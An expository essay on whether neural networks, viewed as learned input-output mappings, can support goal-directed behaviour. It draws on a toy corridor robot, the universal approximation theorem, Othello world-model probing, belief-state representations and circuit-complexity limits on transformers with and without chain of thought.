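# What neural networks can represent as learned mappings, and what else goal-directed behaviour requires

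## Networks as mappings and what goal-directed behaviour involves

A neural network is a mathematical function that takes in numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and outputs other numbers, such as a probability for each thing the photograph might show. Such functions now recognise speech, write software and steer robots. Artificial intelligence researchers disagree about whether such a function can also have a goal, judge what is at stake, select what to attend to, plan and remember, or whether those abilities need further machinery. Much of the disagreement depends on which parts of a system they count as the network rather than as further machinery.

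### The function and its training

A neural network is usually written f_θ(x), where x is the input and θ (theta) stands for the parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the network. Section *8.1 Feedforward Neural Networks* of Poole and Mackworth's 2023 textbook describes the network as a chain of simpler functions called layers, each feeding the next: f(x) = fₙ(…f₂(f₁(x))). A layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes each sum through a nonlinear function. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Without the nonlinear step, the layers would be equivalent to a single layer, because a linear function of a linear function is still linear.

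One of the textbook's examples is a network that recognises handwritten digits. It takes 784 pixel values, passes them through 512 intermediate units and gives ten probabilities, one for each digit, so θ consists of 407,050 numbers. These parameters start at random values. The training program runs a batch of labelled images through the network, measures the error in the outputs, works backwards through the layers to find how the error depends on each parameter, and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. The error is the training objective here, meaning the quantity that training increases or decreases. After five passes through 60,000 images, the network correctly classified 97.0 per cent of test images it had not seen in training.

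Using the network is a different process from training it. A forward pass computes the output from an input with the parameters θ fixed, so no input changes them. The training objective plays no part in this computation, so an engineer could delete the error formula and the labels and the network would still output the same digits. The trained network is a learned mapping, a function from inputs to outputs whose parameters came from training.

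Large language models are also learned mappings, and almost all of them are transformers. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (Kolaitis and Sengupta, 2026) describes the design step by step. The transformer turns each token (a word or a piece of one) into a list of numbers. Its layers then let every position in the text draw information from other positions, in proportions called attention weights, which the network computes for each text using parameters that stay fixed. The network outputs one further token. To produce a paragraph, the system repeatedly appends the new token to the text and runs the network on the result. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token of human writing. Many then continue with reinforcement learning, in which the system acts and receives a number called a reward, and training adjusts its parameters to increase rewards.

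### A map without a destination

Many people feel that a trained network holds knowledge about the world and that something else must supply the goals. On this view, the network is like a road map. Two drivers can carry the same accurate map and set off in opposite directions, because the map doesn't specify a destination.

In *How Does Recent AI Progress Affect The Bostromian Paradigm?* (Slate Star Codex, 2016), the blogger Scott Alexander described an early version of the view that, although networks had learned to recognise dogs, general intelligence would require a program that *wants* to recognise dogs. On this view, the wanting would come from some new architecture, probably closer to ordinary programming. Alexander also presented a biologist's view that the brain's motivation system consists of much the same cells as its perceptual system and probably evolved from a common root, so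 an explanation of one should go a long way towards explaining the other.

Researchers at LawZero, a group that works on safe AI, want to build on the distinction between understanding the world and having preferences about it. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) start from the laws of physics, which predict where an apple will fall but include no preference about where it lands. They argue that a machine could likewise understand the world to any depth and prefer nothing. A language model that only predicts text has no goal in their sense, but they think it can easily acquire one through further training or through the software around it.

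Richard Sutton, a founder of reinforcement learning, took a stricter view in Patel's interview *Richard Sutton* (2025). He called having a goal the essence of intelligence and denied that language models have one. When Patel suggested that next-token prediction was their goal, Sutton replied, "That's not a goal. It doesn't change the world." Patel then pointed to a model that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton accepted that in mathematics a system can have the goal of finding a proof, and that these models are in some way given that goal. His objection then shifted to the physical world, where he said a system has to learn how things work from the consequences of its own actions.

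The map analogy suits networks whose output describes something, but networks that output actions are more like signposts than maps. If the post at every junction points along the road to one town, a driver who follows them all will arrive there, even if no post names the town. *Agents and Devices* (2018), by Orseau and colleagues, gives the example of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go, which contains a network that plays at a high level without searching through future moves. A mechanical account of that network is a huge list of arbitrary-looking weights. The description "it wants to win" is far shorter and predicts the moves rather well.

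### A robot in a corridor

For example, a robot moves along five cells in a row, with a charger in cell 1 and a parcel in cell 5. Its inputs are its position p and its remaining battery b. On each turn it moves one cell left or right, which uses one unit of battery. A full battery holds eight units, and the charger refills it whenever the robot enters cell 1. The robot picks up the parcel on reaching it, and its task is to bring the parcel back to the charger without running out of battery.

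A policy is a mapping from what a system has observed to what it does next. The robot's policy could be a table with forty rows, one for each combination of cell and battery level. Here are some of them:

| Cell | Battery | Moves needed to reach cell 5 and return to cell 1 | Policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 8 | right |
| 3 | 6 | 6 | right |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | left |
| 4 | 5 | 5 | right |
| 4 | 4 | 5 | left |
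| 5 | any | 4 | left |

From cell p the round trip takes 9 − p moves. The robot should therefore go right when p + b is at least 9, and left otherwise, except that in cell 5 it always turns back. A network with two intermediate units can do this:

h₁ = max(0, p + b)

h₂ = max(0, p − 4)

f_θ(p, b) = h₁ − 10h₂ − 8.5

The robot moves right if the result is positive and left if it is negative. In cell 3 with six units of battery, the result is 9 − 0 − 8.5 = 0.5, so it goes right. With five units, the result is −0.5, so it goes left. The network's second unit is zero everywhere except in cell 5, where it makes the total negative. Nine parameters (four weights on p and b, the rest constants and output weights) replace forty rows. These nine were chosen by hand, but training could find others that give the same moves.

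In 1989, researchers already disagreed about whether anything could act sensibly in this way outside a toy world. Ginsberg (1989), in *Universal Planning*, argued that a table of what to do in every situation must in general grow exponentially with the complexity of the domain, so an effective system has to do some reasoning before it acts. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, replied that this counting argument concerns arbitrary functions, whereas the functions linking perception to action are highly structured. His program Blockhead copied a stack of lettered blocks. With 45 blocks there are about 10⁵⁶ arrangements, and Blockhead acted correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 logic gates. This answers the objection about table size, but it is weaker support for a pure mapping from current sensor readings to actions, because Blockhead also kept a few movable markers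 on its image of the scene, which gave it a small memory of where it had been looking. Chapman accepted that many tasks do require making and using plans.

### Robot, thermostat, classifier

As a working definition, goal-directed behaviour is behaviour that brings about an outcome from many starting points and changes when circumstances or the desired outcome change. The digit reader does not meet this definition because, although it gives a good answer for each image, its answers do not bring about any outcome. If it calls a 7 a 1, the next image is the same as if it had answered correctly. Fornasiere and colleagues also deny that an ordinary classifier is goal-directed, but they say it has a preference if its designers give one class double weight in training. Under the working definition, the weighted classifier is still not goal-directed, because a bias in its answers does not direct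 anything towards an outcome.

A thermostat comes closer to goal-directed behaviour. Lambert's book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes its policy as a function of temperature that turns the heater on below 70°F and off otherwise. The thermostat brings a room to the set temperature from any colder start, and it holds a different temperature if someone turns the dial. But *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) shows that if the heater were rewired to cool the room, the thermostat would still switch it on in the cold. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) gives a related reason for not counting the thermostat as an agent: it compares the temperature with a setpoint but revises nothing. The philosopher Daniel Dennett placed the thermostat right on the boundary. Orseau and colleagues explain that this is because "if cold, start heating" and "keep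 the room near the set temperature" are about equally simple descriptions of it.

Unlike the thermostat, the corridor robot balances two concerns, so in the same cell it can turn either way depending on its battery. But if the charger and the parcel are swapped, its fixed policy fails as badly as the rewired thermostat. A robot low on power still heads for cell 1, finds the parcel there, and runs out of power against the wall. Its inputs carry no information about the swap. If they included the positions of the charger and the parcel, a fixed mapping could give the right move for either layout, so whether behaviour is goal-directed depends partly on the mapping's inputs.

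Kenton and colleagues base a formal definition on this kind of change. They propose that an agent is distinguished by the fact that it would choose a different policy if its actions had different effects. In their example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares. Ice makes it slip the wrong way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7 if it goes right, and 0.3 if it goes left. If the 0.9 is changed to 0.1, these two probabilities swap, and a mouse that learns of the change goes left.

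By this test, a policy trained with reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent, but the training process that produced it is, because training in a changed world would have produced a different policy. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. That seems right for the corridor robot, but it is less clear for a system that can read a description of the change in its input and act on it without any change to θ. There is also no agreed measure of goal-directedness. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds problems with tests of behaviour and with tests of a network's internals.

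### What a goal-directed system has to do

Several jobs hide inside the word "goal-directed", and a system may do some of them well and others not at all.

Goal-directed behaviour requires a goal. *General agents contain world models* (2025) defines a simple goal as a set of desired states and a time by which the system should reach them, such as "next" or "eventually". For example, the robot's parcel should eventually be in cell 1. Keeping the battery charged is another sort of goal, which the robot must meet the whole time. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) makes the same distinction for a self-driving car, which can drop its destination as a goal on arrival but must respect its safety constraints throughout.

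When two goals conflict, the system has to evaluate outcomes. In cell 3 with five units left, the robot could reach the parcel, but on the way back it would run out of power in cell 2, one cell short of the charger. Someone or something has to decide whether collecting the parcel is worth stranding the robot. Reinforcement learning handles such delayed consequences with a value function, which estimates the total future reward to expect from a situation. A cell with no reward of its own can have a high value if it leads to reward later.

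The robot reads only two numbers, so it doesn't need to select among its inputs. With a camera and a microphone, it would have far more input than it could use, most of it irrelevant at any moment. *Causality in the human niche* (2025) gives the example of a cyclist whose tyre goes flat on the way to meet a friend. Fixing the bicycle becomes the immediate goal, and properties of the bicycle that did not matter a minute earlier become relevant.

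Prediction and planning matter because actions have later effects. A planning robot would use a world model, a component that predicts how situations change, to test "right, right, then four times left" before moving, and would find that the battery runs out. The table gives the same decision without any prediction at run time because its author had already counted the moves. If the corridor changes, only the planning robot can recount the moves, and it needs an up-to-date model to do so.

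The corridor policy is worst at memory. If the robot starts in cell 3 with a full battery, it reaches the parcel with six units left. It then steps back to cell 4 with five units and, following the table, goes right again, because neither its position nor its battery level records that it already has the parcel. After this unnecessary second visit to cell 5, it gets home on its last unit of charge. No choice of θ can fix this for every starting point, because a robot in cell 4 with five units should go right if it is empty-handed and left if it is carrying the parcel, but the policy receives the same input in both cases.

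### Three places for extra architecture

The claim that the network needs extra architecture beyond its learned mapping can mean three different things, depending on where that architecture sits.

The additional requirement can be a dedicated module in the running system. The robot might have a separate "hunger" unit that monitors the battery and overrides the policy when charge runs low. Removing the unit would change the behaviour at once. In this sense, the claim that the network needs more is about what the finished machine contains, and a single network that did the same job without the module would be evidence against that claim. A structure that forms inside θ during training is not extra architecture, even if it does a job that a designer would have given to a module.

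Other machinery is used only during training. Reinforcement learning needs a reward, and it often uses a critic, a trained component that computes a value function. According to *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026), the critic for a language model estimates the expected future reward at every point of a partly written answer. The training program compares these estimates with the actual rewards and uses the difference to adjust the policy. After training, developers can discard the critic without changing the policy's output. The critic is optional even during training. *Unlocking the Critic* (2026) reports that current practice mostly replaces this second network, which is as large as the policy, with a baseline computed from several answers to the same prompt. The claim that "the network needs a reward" is therefore about how training finds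 a good θ, and it is compatible with the trained mapping needing nothing more.

The third place is a program around the network. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) calls such a program a harness and describes it as the loop, tools, context management and guardrails around a model. A line of code that wrote "parcel on board" into the robot's next input would end the dithering in cell 4, if the policy accepted the note as a third input. The network may then be adequate as a component, even though one forward pass on its own is not enough. Such additions can also become unnecessary. Anthropic warns that a harness encodes assumptions about what the model cannot do, and that these become outdated as models improve.

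Sutton wants a system that learns from its own actions and their rewards for as long as it operates, which would make training a permanent part of the running system. Critics of language models who want only better rewards before release, or an external memory and a loop that calls the model repeatedly, are asking for a much smaller change.

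## Which functions a network can represent

The word "represent" has two meanings in research on neural networks. A network represents a function when it gives that function's output for every input. It represents a state of the world when its activations, the numbers its units produce, carry information about that state. The nine-parameter network that steers the corridor robot represents a policy in the first sense. A network that reads a list of chess moves represents the position in the second sense if its activations carry information about where the pieces stand. Two networks can compute the same function while their activations carry different information, so each kind of claim needs its own evidence.

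### Building a curve out of tents

In 1989 the mathematician George Cybenko proved a result that became known as the universal approximation theorem. It concerns networks with one intermediate layer, whose output is a weighted sum:

f_θ(x) = a₁σ(w₁·x + b₁) + … + a_Nσ(w_N·x + b_N)

Here σ is the nonlinear function in each unit, and Cybenko assumed that it is continuous and rises from 0 to 1. With enough units N and suitable parameters, f_θ can then match any continuous function g whose inputs all lie between 0 and 1, to within any tolerance above 0 at every input. Kurt Hornik showed in 1991 that the result holds for any continuous, bounded σ that isn't constant, and for inputs from any closed and bounded region.

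A rectified linear unit is not bounded, because its output keeps growing with its input. But relu(x) − relu(x − 1) rises from 0 to 1 and stays there, so pairs of these units meet Cybenko's condition. Three of them make a tent:

tent(x) = relu(x) − 2relu(x − 1) + relu(x − 2)

The tent is zero up to x = 0. It then climbs to 1 at x = 1, where the second unit switches on and turns the slope downwards. At x = 2 the third unit cancels the slope, and the tent stays at zero from there on.

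Sums of tents can approximate a curve. For example, tents at 0, 1, 2, 3 and 4 with heights 0, 1, 4, 9 and 16 approximate x² between 0 and 4. Neighbouring tents overlap, and their sum is a straight line from each peak to the next. At x = 2.5 the sum is half of 4 plus half of 9, or 6.5, while the true value is 6.25. This error of 0.25 is the largest in the range. Placing the tents twice as densely cuts the largest error to a quarter, and repeated doubling brings it below any tolerance.

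The intermediate layer is essential. *Multilayer Perceptrons*, a book chapter sceptical of such networks as models of the mind, gives the standard example of "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. A single threshold unit can't compute it, because no straight line separates the true cases from the false ones. Adding two intermediate units solves the problem. One switches on if at least one input is true, the other only if both are, and the output unit subtracts the second from the first.

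### What the theorem leaves out

The theorem puts no limit on the size of the network. Five tents were enough for one input, but a grid with ten bumps along each axis needs 100 for two inputs and 10⁷⁸⁴ for the 784 pixels of a handwritten digit. The digit network from the previous section can use just 512 intermediate units because it only has to handle digits, which have far more structure than arbitrary patterns of pixels. As *Multilayer Perceptrons* stresses, the proofs establish that each function can be approximated by some network, perhaps a different one each time. They don't show that a network of a given size, such as 30 intermediate units, can approximate every function.

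The theorem also does not cover training. Even if a suitable θ exists, the training program may settle on a worse one because it only takes small steps that reduce the error. There may also be too few examples to determine the right function. The chapter's example is the function that copies its input to its output. All these networks can represent it, but in some cases they fail to learn it from examples.

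The theorem doesn't apply outside the range of the examples. At x = 10, the sum of tents gives 0 instead of 100. Another network might match this sum exactly between 0 and 4 and then continue the last line upwards, giving 58 at x = 10. The fit between 0 and 4 gives no reason to prefer 0, 58 or the correct answer, 100.

Conventional programs that manipulate symbols can also approximate any such function, so the chapter calls universality a red herring in the dispute between these programs and networks. A transformer has the same number of layers however long its input is, which restricts what it can compute in one pass.

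### The best policy is a function

The theorem rules out one account of what networks lack. Suppose a goal amounts to a score for each complete run, a run lasts a fixed number of steps, and there are finitely many possible observations and actions. Suppose also that the environment responds to the system's actions with fixed probabilities. A history is everything the system has observed and done so far.

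At the last step, every history has at least one action with the highest expected score, and we can record one such action for each history. At the step before, each action leads to histories that already have a recorded action, so we can calculate its expected score and again record a best action. Repeating this back to the first step gives a function from histories to actions, and no other policy has a higher expected score. Choosing at random can't do better, because a random mixture of actions has an expected score equal to the average of their scores, which is never above the highest.

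A network can compute the function from each history to its best action. Suppose each history has its own point in the input space, with a target output of 1 for the best action and 0 for the others. Some network comes within 0.4 of all these targets, so its largest output is always the one for the best action. Choosing the action with the largest output therefore reproduces the best policy exactly, although the network only approximates the targets.

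The corridor robot dithered in cell 4 because its inputs didn't record whether it was carrying the parcel. A policy that takes the whole history as input avoids this problem, because the history includes the visit to cell 5. So for a fixed goal and environment, the right behaviour is the kind of thing a network can compute, and whatever is missing must be something else.

The conditions exclude some cases. A random choice may be better against a rival who can read the robot's program in advance, because that rival responds to the policy itself as well as to its actions. The argument also takes the goal as given. It does not explain where the goal came from or establish whether any realistic training would find the function.

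### A table with 10²⁰ rows

The same argument applies to a lookup table, which few people would credit with a mind. In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block described a machine whose programmers have listed every sensible conversation up to a certain length. It looks up the conversation so far and outputs the next line. Block used it to argue against the idea that behaving intelligently is all there is to intelligence. The machine would converse sensibly, but he held that the only intelligence it showed was that of its programmers. A table from histories to actions is also a function, so if computing the best policy were enough for having a goal, a table that listed the best action for each history would have one.

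Such a table can be built only for tiny problems. With 10 possible observations at each step, a run of 20 steps has 10²⁰ possible sequences of observations, and the table needs a row for each. Actions don't add to the count because the table determines them. At one byte per row, the table would fill 100 million one-terabyte disks, and writing it at a billion rows a second would take about 3,000 years. Extending the run to 40 steps would square the number of rows, to 10⁴⁰.

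If someone did build the table, it would do well by the working definition of goal-directed behaviour. It would bring the parcel home from every start, and if the observations showed that the charger had moved, the rows for those observations would send the robot to the new place. "It is fetching the parcel" is also a much shorter description than 10²⁰ rows, which counts in the table's favour under Orseau and colleagues' approach. By Kenton and colleagues' test, however, neither the finished table nor a frozen policy is an agent, and only the process that filled in the table would count as one.

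The table's contents support that second verdict, because no part of the table represents the parcel or the destination. To change the destination to cell 2, someone would have to work out the rows again, whereas in a planning program they might only have to change a setting. It seems fairest to say that the table's behaviour is goal-directed, but that the pursuit of the goal took place in the process that produced the table.

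This objection has less force against real networks because they are too small to be tables. Even a trillion parameters are a hundred million times fewer than the rows above, so a network that acts well across that many histories has to use the same parameters for many of them. One way to do this is to keep track of the state of the world. The corridor robot has many possible histories, but only the cell, the battery level and whether the parcel is on board matter, which gives 80 situations. Another way is to accumulate rules of thumb that usually give the right action without representing the situation as a whole. Researchers look at activations because behaviour alone may not show which of these a network is doing.

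### The Othello board

Networks can develop useful internal variables that nobody supplied. In 1986 Geoffrey Hinton trained a small network on 100 of the 104 facts about relationships in two family trees. *Multilayer Perceptrons* reports that it got all four remaining facts right in one run and three in another. Some intermediate units seemed to encode a person's generation and family branch, neither of which appeared in the input.

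The best-known modern experiment uses Othello, a game played on an 8 × 8 board. Each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour, so a list of moves doesn't directly show who owns which square. Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained an eight-layer transformer to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. It was given only the list of squares played, not the board or the rules. In new games, its top prediction was illegal 0.01 per cent of the time, compared with 93.29 per cent before training. The researchers then trained another copy on data that left out every game starting with a particular one of the four possible opening moves, which removed a quarter of the possible games. Its error rate on the full range of games was still only 0.02 per cent, so it can't have memorised those games.

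Li and colleagues looked for the board by training probes, which are small classifiers that predict something from a network's activations, in this case the contents of each square. Their nonlinear probe was wrong about only 1.7 per cent of squares at the best layer. On an untrained network, the same kind of probe was wrong about a quarter of them. But a linear probe, which can only take weighted sums, never got below 20 per cent error. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the nonlinear probe may therefore have been working out the board by itself.

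Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, settled the question by changing the probes' labels. Linear probes for "black", "white" and "empty" were about 75 per cent accurate, while probes for "mine", "yours" and "empty", relative to the player about to move, were 99.6 per cent accurate. The relative encoding is sensible because it makes the rule for a legal move the same for both players.

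Information can be present in activations without affecting the output, so both teams also edited the network's representation of the board. Li and colleagues altered the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc on one square, then compared the network's predictions with the moves that would be legal on the altered board. The edit reduced the average number of errors per position from 2.68 to 0.12, and the method worked even for boards that can't arise in legal play. Nanda and colleagues reduced the errors to 0.10 just by adding the direction for "mine" or "yours" to the activations at each layer. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) suggests that editing one layer may not be enough because several layers build up the board gradually and use it along the way.

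These edits show how the network differs from a lookup table, which has no entry for a square that someone could change to alter the responses to many histories at once. They don't give the network a preference about the game. Its training games were played without strategy, so it learned to treat all legal moves alike, whether they win or lose.

### How well the Othello result has held up

Later work has confirmed that the networks represent the board internally. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026), in *MetaOthello*, trained single networks on two games with different rules for capturing discs. The directions used to edit the represented board in one game worked almost as well in the other as that game's own directions. When they scrambled the names of the squares in another version, the two games' board directions looked unrelated, but a rotation aligned them almost exactly, with a similarity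 of 0.98 compared with 0.68 for random directions.

It is less certain how much the network relies on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that from about the middle of the game, the network identifies some legal moves correctly in an earlier layer than the full board. Simpler rules may be enough when few squares are empty, although editing the board still worked late in the game. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) describes attempts to trick game-playing networks into illegal moves. When an attack succeeded, the board read by the probe was usually still correct, so the network made the mistake despite having the information. Training a network to report the board as well as the next move barely reduced its mistakes.

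Training data also affects what a network learns. Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, recount that a network trained on championship games, unlike one trained on random games, can accept a move after one sequence and reject it after another that leads to the same board. Even the network trained on random games is less reliable than its 0.01 per cent error rate suggests, because that rate counts only the top-ranked move. When Cao and colleagues added up the probability the network gave to all illegal moves, the total grew during the game and reached 7.1 per cent near the end.

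The most serious challenge comes from Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), who asked in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* whether networks use the board when they learn something new. They gave every board a random label of 0 or 1, trained the network further on a few examples, and compared its answers for different games that reached the same board. A transformer that had learned Othello gave matching answers 70 per cent of the time, and so did one that had never seen the game. The Othello network was worse than the other at telling different boards apart, and tended to confuse boards with the same legal moves.

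The same team trained a transformer on simulated planetary orbits, and it predicted positions almost perfectly. But after further training to predict gravitational force, its answers implied a different and nonsensical law for each of five samples of solar systems. Vafa and colleagues conclude that such networks rely on task-specific heuristics. This is compatible with the editing experiments, because a network can use its representation of the board for the task it was trained on without using it for a new task. This is a limitation for goal-directed behaviour, where changing the goal changes the task.

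### Belief states

In Othello the moves determine the board, but a robot with a faulty sensor has to act without being sure of the state of the world. The best summary of its history is a belief state, which gives a probability to each possible state. If two histories lead to the same belief state, the same action is best after both, so a policy can take the belief state as its input and ignore the rest of the history.

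Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, illustrate this with a source that repeats a cycle of 0, then 1, then a random digit. An observer who joins at an unknown point gives each of the three positions a probability of 1/3. If the first digit is 1, the source was either at its fixed 1 or, half as probably, at a random digit that happened to be 1. The observer now gives a probability of 2/3 to the random digit coming next and 1/3 to the 0. If another 1 follows, it must have been the random digit, and the observer is certain that a 0 comes next. In general, if η is the list of probabilities before a symbol x appears, the new list is

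η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**)

T⁽ˣ⁾ is a table of the probabilities that the source moves from one state to another while producing x. The denominator is the sum of the numerator over all states, so dividing by it makes the probabilities sum to 1.

The researchers trained transformers to predict the next symbol from sources of this kind, without showing them the hidden states. For a source with three states, the correct beliefs form a fractal when plotted as points in a triangle. A linear map from the network's 64 activations reproduced the fractal. When they shuffled the beliefs among the inputs, the pattern collapsed to a single point, so the map had not imposed the shape on the data.

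Another source had 36 belief states, many of which imply the same prediction for the next symbol. A network that stored only its next prediction would merge those states. Shai and colleagues found that distances between activations closely matched distances between beliefs (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect match) and matched differences in the next prediction much less well (0.31). The activations therefore carried information that would matter only for later predictions. The study didn't establish how the network updates its beliefs. *Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations* (2025) describes the same geometry in recurrent networks.

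Belief states can also become too large. Five independent sources with three dimensions each have 3⁵ = 243 combinations, and a belief about all the combinations varies in 242 dimensions. Separate beliefs about each source need only 10. Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026), in *Transformers learn factored representations*, found that a network trained on the combined output ended up using about 10, although nothing in its data marked out the five sources. When the sources were not quite independent, the network still began with separate beliefs and added dimensions only later in training. Representing parts of the world separately is one way for a network to avoid the exponential growth that makes lookup tables impossible.

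All these sources were artificial. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (Jerpelea, 2026) came closer to real language. One model wrote ordinary text while a hidden variable with eight values nudged its choice of words. The variable moved around a ring, staying at each value for about 20 tokens. A transformer trained from scratch on this text represented a noisy version of the correct beliefs (R² = 0.49). A linear readout identified the current value 58 per cent of the time, compared with 76 per cent for an ideal observer who knew exactly how the text was made. But a second network, trained on text in which the variable jumped to any value at random, reached an R² of 0.41 on the same documents. Most of the first network's R² therefore came from recognising the eight values, and only a small part from learning how the variable moves.

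Evidence from large models trained on real text is more limited. In *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders*, Levinson (2026) searched Google's Gemma-2-9B for groups of internal features that behave like a belief over several possibilities. In five of the 13 candidate groups, a mixture of the features predicted the model's next word better than any single feature did. None of three randomly assembled groups passed the same test. Only one of the five also has support from editing, and it seems to track whether a passage is in the first, second or third person. Levinson calls the findings preliminary. They will be hard to confirm because nobody has a list of the true hidden states behind ordinary writing to compare them with.

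## What one pass can compute and what a loop and memory add

The universal approximation theorem allows a larger network for a larger problem, but a language model has to process short and long texts with the same layers.

### A fixed number of layers

Each layer of a transformer can use only what the layers below it have produced. In a model with 60 layers, a result that first appears in layer 60 can't return to layer 1 during the same pass. A longer input gives each layer more positions to process in parallel but doesn't add layers. One pass can therefore carry out only a limited number of steps that each depend on the one before, and the limit is the same for a ten-word question as for a thousand-page file.

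Many long problems don't need successive steps. For example, an attention layer can average a million numbers in one step by giving every position the same weight.

Complexity theorists make the limit precise with circuits, which are networks of gates that each take in 0s and 1s and output a 0 or a 1. The depth of a circuit is the number of gates on the longest path from an input to the output. TC⁰ is the class of yes-or-no problems that circuits can solve when their depth is the same for inputs of every length n, their number of gates grows no faster than some fixed power of n, and each gate computes AND, OR, NOT or majority. A majority gate outputs 1 if more than half of its inputs are 1, and it can have any number of inputs, so the circuit can count. Without majority gates, the circuits can solve only a smaller class of problems called AC⁰.

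A transformer that writes no intermediate steps can solve only problems in TC⁰, according to results that Kolaitis and Sengupta survey. The proof replaces every operation with a small circuit, using majority gates for the averages that attention computes. Each layer becomes a circuit of constant depth, so a fixed number of layers also has constant depth.

The result assumes that the network stores each number with a precision proportional to log n bits, where n is the number of tokens, or roughly 20 bits for a million tokens. If the number of bits stays fixed as texts get longer, attention spread evenly over all the tokens eventually rounds to zero for each one, and the network can solve only problems in AC⁰. The TC⁰ limit would not hold with unlimited precision, but no real computer has that. The limit is also close to exact, because transformers with log n bits can solve every problem in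 TC⁰ if the list of numbers at each position can lengthen with the input.

### Shuffling five cups

Suppose five cups stand in a row in the order ABCDE. "Swap" exchanges the first two cups, and "shift" moves the first cup to the end. A swap followed by a shift gives BACDE and then ACDEB. A shift followed by a swap gives BCDEA and then CBDEA. Lists of these two instructions can produce all 120 arrangements of the cups. The problem is to find the final arrangement after following a given list.

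If every instruction were a shift, the network could count them and take the remainder after dividing by five. With swaps mixed in, the order matters and counting is not enough. In the 1980s David Barrington proved that composing rearrangements of five objects is among the hardest problems in NC¹, the class of problems that circuits of two-input gates can solve with depth proportional to log n. If TC⁰ contained the cups problem, it would therefore contain all of NC¹. Four cups would be easier, because rearrangements of four objects split into stages that need only counting.

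Logarithmic depth is enough because any two neighbouring instructions can be combined into one rearrangement. A first round of pairing turns 1,024 instructions into 512 rearrangements, a second turns those into 256, and the tenth leaves one. A million instructions take 20 rounds. The number of rounds grows slowly but without limit, so a network with a fixed number of layers will have too few for long enough sequences unless it has a faster method.

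Most researchers believe that no constant-depth method exists (TC⁰ ≠ NC¹), but this still seems to be unproved. Kolaitis and Sengupta's August 2026 survey lists as open whether TC⁰ equals P, a class that contains NC¹, and a proof that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹ would have settled that question. The situation could change quickly, because AI systems have begun to prove limits of this general kind. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026) described OpenAI's proof of a minimum amount of computation needed to multiply matrices. He had never expected such a proof to be much easier than proving P ≠ NP. None of the proofs he described shows that TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

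Even if the separation holds, it implies little about lists of realistic length. Brösamle and Eckstein (2026) proved in *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* that a transformer can run any finite automaton in one pass if its depth and width grow with the logarithm of the input length. A finite automaton is a machine with a fixed set of states that reads one symbol at a time, and the cups are an automaton with 120 states. Thirty rounds of pairing are enough for a billion instructions, so a deep model could in principle follow very long shuffles without writing anything. Brösamle and Eckstein add that transformers are hard to train on such tasks.

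Another limit doesn't depend on any unproved separation between complexity classes. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (Kurtulush, 2026) recounts a theorem of Chen, Peng and Wu that a transformer with L layers can't apply L functions in sequence once the input is long enough. Kurtulush calculated that, for Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model with 28 layers, the theorem starts to apply only when the number of input tokens has more than 10³⁴ digits.

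### Feeding the output back

In normal use, a language model runs again for each new token, and every pass starts from the first layer. If F(w) is the token that the network outputs for the text w, the process is

w₀ = w

wᵢ₊₁ = wᵢ followed by F(wᵢ)

The cups problem now needs only a fixed number of layers, because the network writes down the arrangement after each instruction. At each step, it finds the last arrangement it wrote, finds the next instruction and applies it, which takes the same small amount of work however long the list is. Researchers call this kind of writing a chain of thought.

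The results in the table come from Kolaitis and Sengupta's survey, except the one about finite automata, which comes from *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026).

| Intermediate tokens for an input of length n | Problems the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only those in TC⁰ |
| About log n | Still only those in TC⁰ |
| About n | All those a finite automaton can solve, including the cups, but none that need more than about n² steps of ordinary computation |
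| Up to a fixed power of n | Exactly those in P |
| No limit | All those any computer can solve |

P is the class of yes-or-no problems that an ordinary program can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the input length n, such as n² or n³. A transformer that generates a polynomial number of intermediate tokens can't go beyond P, because each pass takes a polynomial number of operations, and the total over a polynomial number of passes is still polynomial.

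The proof shows that the transformer can solve every problem in P by having it simulate a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer. This machine has a head that moves along a tape of cells. At each step it reads a symbol, writes one, updates its internal state and moves. The transformer writes a token for each step, recording the new state, the symbol written and the movement. It computes what the head is reading from these earlier tokens, since it has no tape. Suppose the head starts in cell 0 and the first three tokens record "wrote a, moved right", "wrote b, moved right" and "wrote c, moved left". Adding up the movements puts the head in cell 1. The head was last there at the second step, when the machine wrote b, so it now reads b.

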